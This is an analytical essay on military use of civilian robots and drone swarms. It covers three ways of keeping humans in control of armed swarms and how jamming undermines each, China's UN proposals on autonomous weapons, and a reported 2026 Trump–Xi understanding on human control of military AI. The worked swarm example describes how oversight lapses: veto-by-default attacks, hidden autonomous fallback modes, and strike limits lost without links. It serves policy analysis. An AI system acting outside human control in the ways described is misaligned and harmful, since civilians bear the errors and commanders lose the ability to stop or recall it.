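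Swarms have a longer record of demonstrations. In 2017 the state electronics group CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together, a few months after the US military revealed a test in which fighter jets released 103. In 2022 a team from Zhejiang University reported in *Science Robotics* that ten palm-sized drones had flown through a bamboo forest using only onboard cameras and computers, while sharing their planned paths by radio. This is the better example of a swarm because each drone planned its own route, but the experiment did not include radio jamming or attempts to shoot the drones down.

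Hardware is the first reason to doubt that civilian robots will transfer easily to military use. Dust, reflections and overheating already cause problems for humanoids in factories, where the floors are flat and a technician is nearby, and mud, rain and gunfire are worse. The temperature limits in the export rule suggest that robots able to work at −30°C are still unusual enough to be subject to export controls.

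Singleton and colleagues argue that an army can afford to lose many robots if they are cheap, and that a pack can continue when some fail. This works only if the robots fail independently. If each of 100 robot dogs has a 50% chance of breaking down on the way, about 50 will arrive, unless one cause stops all of them. An attack using the wireless flaw that researchers disclosed in several Unitree models in 2025 could have spread from robot to robot, and a jammer affects every machine within range at the same time.

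Jamming is a serious problem for any force that relies on remote control. In Ukraine both sides have responded with drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The other remedy is to let the machine finish its task without an operator. Jamming therefore limits today's swarms but gives armies a reason to remove human control.

Military requirements differ from civilian ones in other ways. A warehouse robot can wait for a cloud server and transmit over Wi-Fi, but on a battlefield its signals would help an enemy find it. Recordings of household tasks such as folding towels won't teach a robot to cross rubble. A military robot also has to work with encrypted radios, run quietly and be simple enough to repair in the field. Navigation, balance, batteries, motors and coordination between machines seem to be the parts of the civilian programme most useful to an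 army. Skill at handling objects could help with loading ammunition or clearing mines, but the robots are still slow at it. Even so, Reuters reported in September 2026 that China's defence industry was speeding up research into military humanoids that combine walking, climbing and handling objects.

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, in which many defence experts worried that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. Their assessments predate most of the robots in this debate, so they are better evidence about military institutions than about current technology.

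This overlap also exists outside China. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The United States also treats imported robots as a security risk. In July 2026 its communications regulator barred new foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids and robot dogs, from receiving the authorisation required for sale there, according to CAICT's *United States* (2026). These parallels weaken any claim that a civilian robot programme reveals aggressive intentions, since every robot industry has some military potential. China's potential is still considerable, because its makers produce far more robots than any other country's and its government has openly planned for the civilian and military sectors to support each other.

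The argument's strongest advocates claim more than the evidence supports. Civilian industry gives the PLA cheaper parts, more engineers and a wide choice of suppliers. But there is no clear evidence yet that the recent embodied intelligence programme, with its training grounds and quotas for factories, has given the PLA a capability it would otherwise lack.

### Human control of a weapon

In civilian systems, human control means a person's real ability to authorise, understand, interrupt or reverse what a machine does. A strike cannot be reversed, so human control of weapons depends on the other three abilities. The person must know enough about the target and its surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful, have time to decide, and be able to stop the attack until shortly before impact.

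Governments and campaigners describe human control over weapons differently. The British organisation Article 36 popularised "meaningful human control" in 2013. The US Defense Department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves more room for a commander to exercise that judgement before launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or select people as targets, and limit the types of target, duration and area of use for other autonomous weapons.

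The three common ways to control a swarm differ most when communications fail. Suppose a commander sends 100 armed drones to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for mobile missile launchers. The drones have links to an operator and to one another, but the enemy jams every link soon after they arrive.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens without links |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike | Looks at each target and says yes | No strikes |
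| Supervising with a veto | Can stop a strike that the drone has announced | Depends on what silence means |
| Setting the mission in advance | Chooses target type, area, time and number of strikes before launch | The drones carry on |

**Approving each strike** gives the operator the most control, if there is time to use it. If all 100 drones find something that might be a launcher and the operator spends 30 seconds on each, the last drone waits 50 minutes, probably longer than its battery lasts. Under pressure, the operator may start approving targets in batches without checking each one. When the communication links fail, the drones should circle, return or land. This is safe, but it lets an enemy stop the whole swarm from attacking by jamming the links. Designers will be tempted to add a fallback mode in which the drones decide for themselves whether to strike, and an inspector would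 have to look for that mode in the software.

**Supervising with a veto** is faster than individual approval. A drone announces its target and attacks after, say, 20 seconds unless the operator objects. But if 100 announcements arrive within ten minutes, the operator has an average of six seconds for each. Once the links fail, the operator cannot object at all. Drones programmed to attack unless vetoed then do so without supervision, while drones that need a continuous signal from the operator stop attacking, as they would under individual approval. Two swarms with the same operator and controls could therefore behave in opposite ways under jamming.

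**Setting the mission in advance** is the form of control that jamming affects least. The commander controls the drones only through limits and information fixed before launch. If the drones examined 1,000 civilian lorries and their software mistook one in 200 for a launcher, they would attack five lorries. Nobody could intervene, or recall the drones if the two sides agreed a ceasefire ten minutes after launch. A smaller area, a shorter mission and reliable recognition of an unusual target would reduce the danger, but would not help much in a city, where the situation can change completely in a few minutes.

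A swarm could also exceed its strike limit if the drones lose their links to each other. If a commander allows a swarm of 100 drones to make 20 strikes, the drones can keep a shared count while connected. Without links, each drone can count only its own strike, so the swarm could make up to 100. It would be safer to arm only 20 of the drones and leave the others to search, because that limit doesn't depend on a radio. Engineers can similarly limit time and range through fuel or battery capacity.

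Some Chinese military research leans towards giving machines their instructions in advance. Singleton and colleagues describe the PLA's approach as "human-set intent, machine-executed operations", in which commanders fix the objectives and limits, and machines carry out the tasks and reassign units as the fight develops. The July 2025 article they cite for the phrase is titled, in their translation, "Foreign Militaries Accelerating Intelligent Empowerment of Combat Force Systems", so it may partly describe what Chinese officers think other armies are doing. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research on lethal drone swarms that could strike with minimal human oversight in urban warfare, particularly in a war over Taiwan. This research shows interest in such weapons, but not that the PLA has decided to field them.

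### China's position in the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to the Russian magazine Profile, supporters of a binding treaty fear indiscriminate strikes, recognition errors and unclear responsibility, while opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel, generally argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, again called for a ban, describing autonomous weapons as politically unacceptable, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026).

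China has taken a position between the two camps. In April 2018 its delegation said it wanted a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its working paper for that year's talks gave such weapons five characteristics:

1. They carry enough explosive or other payload to kill.
2. No person intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
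4. They kill and injure regardless of conditions and targets.
5. They learn from their environment and extend their abilities beyond what people expect.

In a 2022 paper, China proposed two categories of autonomous weapons. It said states should prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined by five characteristics. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous but would have to comply with humanitarian law and remain under human control, including the ability to suspend them at any time.

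Critics object that the ban would apply to almost nothing, because few commanders would want a weapon that attacks at random and cannot be stopped, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. They add that the 2018 proposal covered only use, leaving states free to develop and stockpile the weapons. The researcher Elsa Kania, writing for the legal site Lawfare, called China's approach strategic ambiguity. She noted that on the day of the delegation's announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms. In December 2023, when 152 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, China abstained.

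Chinese diplomats reply that states cannot negotiate a ban until they agree on what it covers, and that a broad definition could obstruct civilian AI and include weapons with ordinary automatic functions. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers, which their 2018 paper took as a model, also gives them a precedent for restricting use without restricting development. China can fairly say that it has offered a binding rule while the United States and Russia have resisted one, but the offer would be more persuasive if the rule constrained a weapon that China might plausibly want.

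The jammed swarm with advance instructions seems to fall between China's two categories. It isn't "acceptable", because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, and nobody can suspend this one while it is jammed. But it also lacks two of the five characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon, because it attacks only vehicles that look like missile launchers and its software need not learn during the mission. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, as critics read the text, China's proposal would leave this one unregulated. Delegates could close the gap by prohibiting any weapon that fails the conditions for "acceptable".

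### What the two leaders said in November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

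China's public account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The quoted passage doesn't mention the military. According to Frudd, Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, without the detail that Bessent had given.

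VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks recorded the agreement. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia did issue a joint declaration the same day, so Washington and Beijing were evidently able to agree on a written text. Its four points covered UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, and the Greek news site Newsbomb, which published the full text, noted that it did not mention AI.

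An earlier exchange on the same subject is better documented. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a Vietnamese report, says that the White House published this commitment and that the Chinese government's own summary repeated it. The commitment was also unenforceable, but both sides had stated it. For the 2026 understanding, the military wording comes only from the American side, and from a Treasury secretary rather than a defence official.

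Even if both leaders accept Bessent's account, his two sentences would apply differently to the swarm of 100 drones. A person was involved in launching the operation, since a commander chose the targets and ordered it. But if each choice of target by a drone counts as a military decision, the drones made many decisions without a person after the enemy jammed their links. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that the governments have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

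Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He wants researchers to work out specific scenarios in which AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. Officials from both countries could begin with a case like the jammed swarm, and each side could put in writing what its drones would have to do when they lose the operator's signal.
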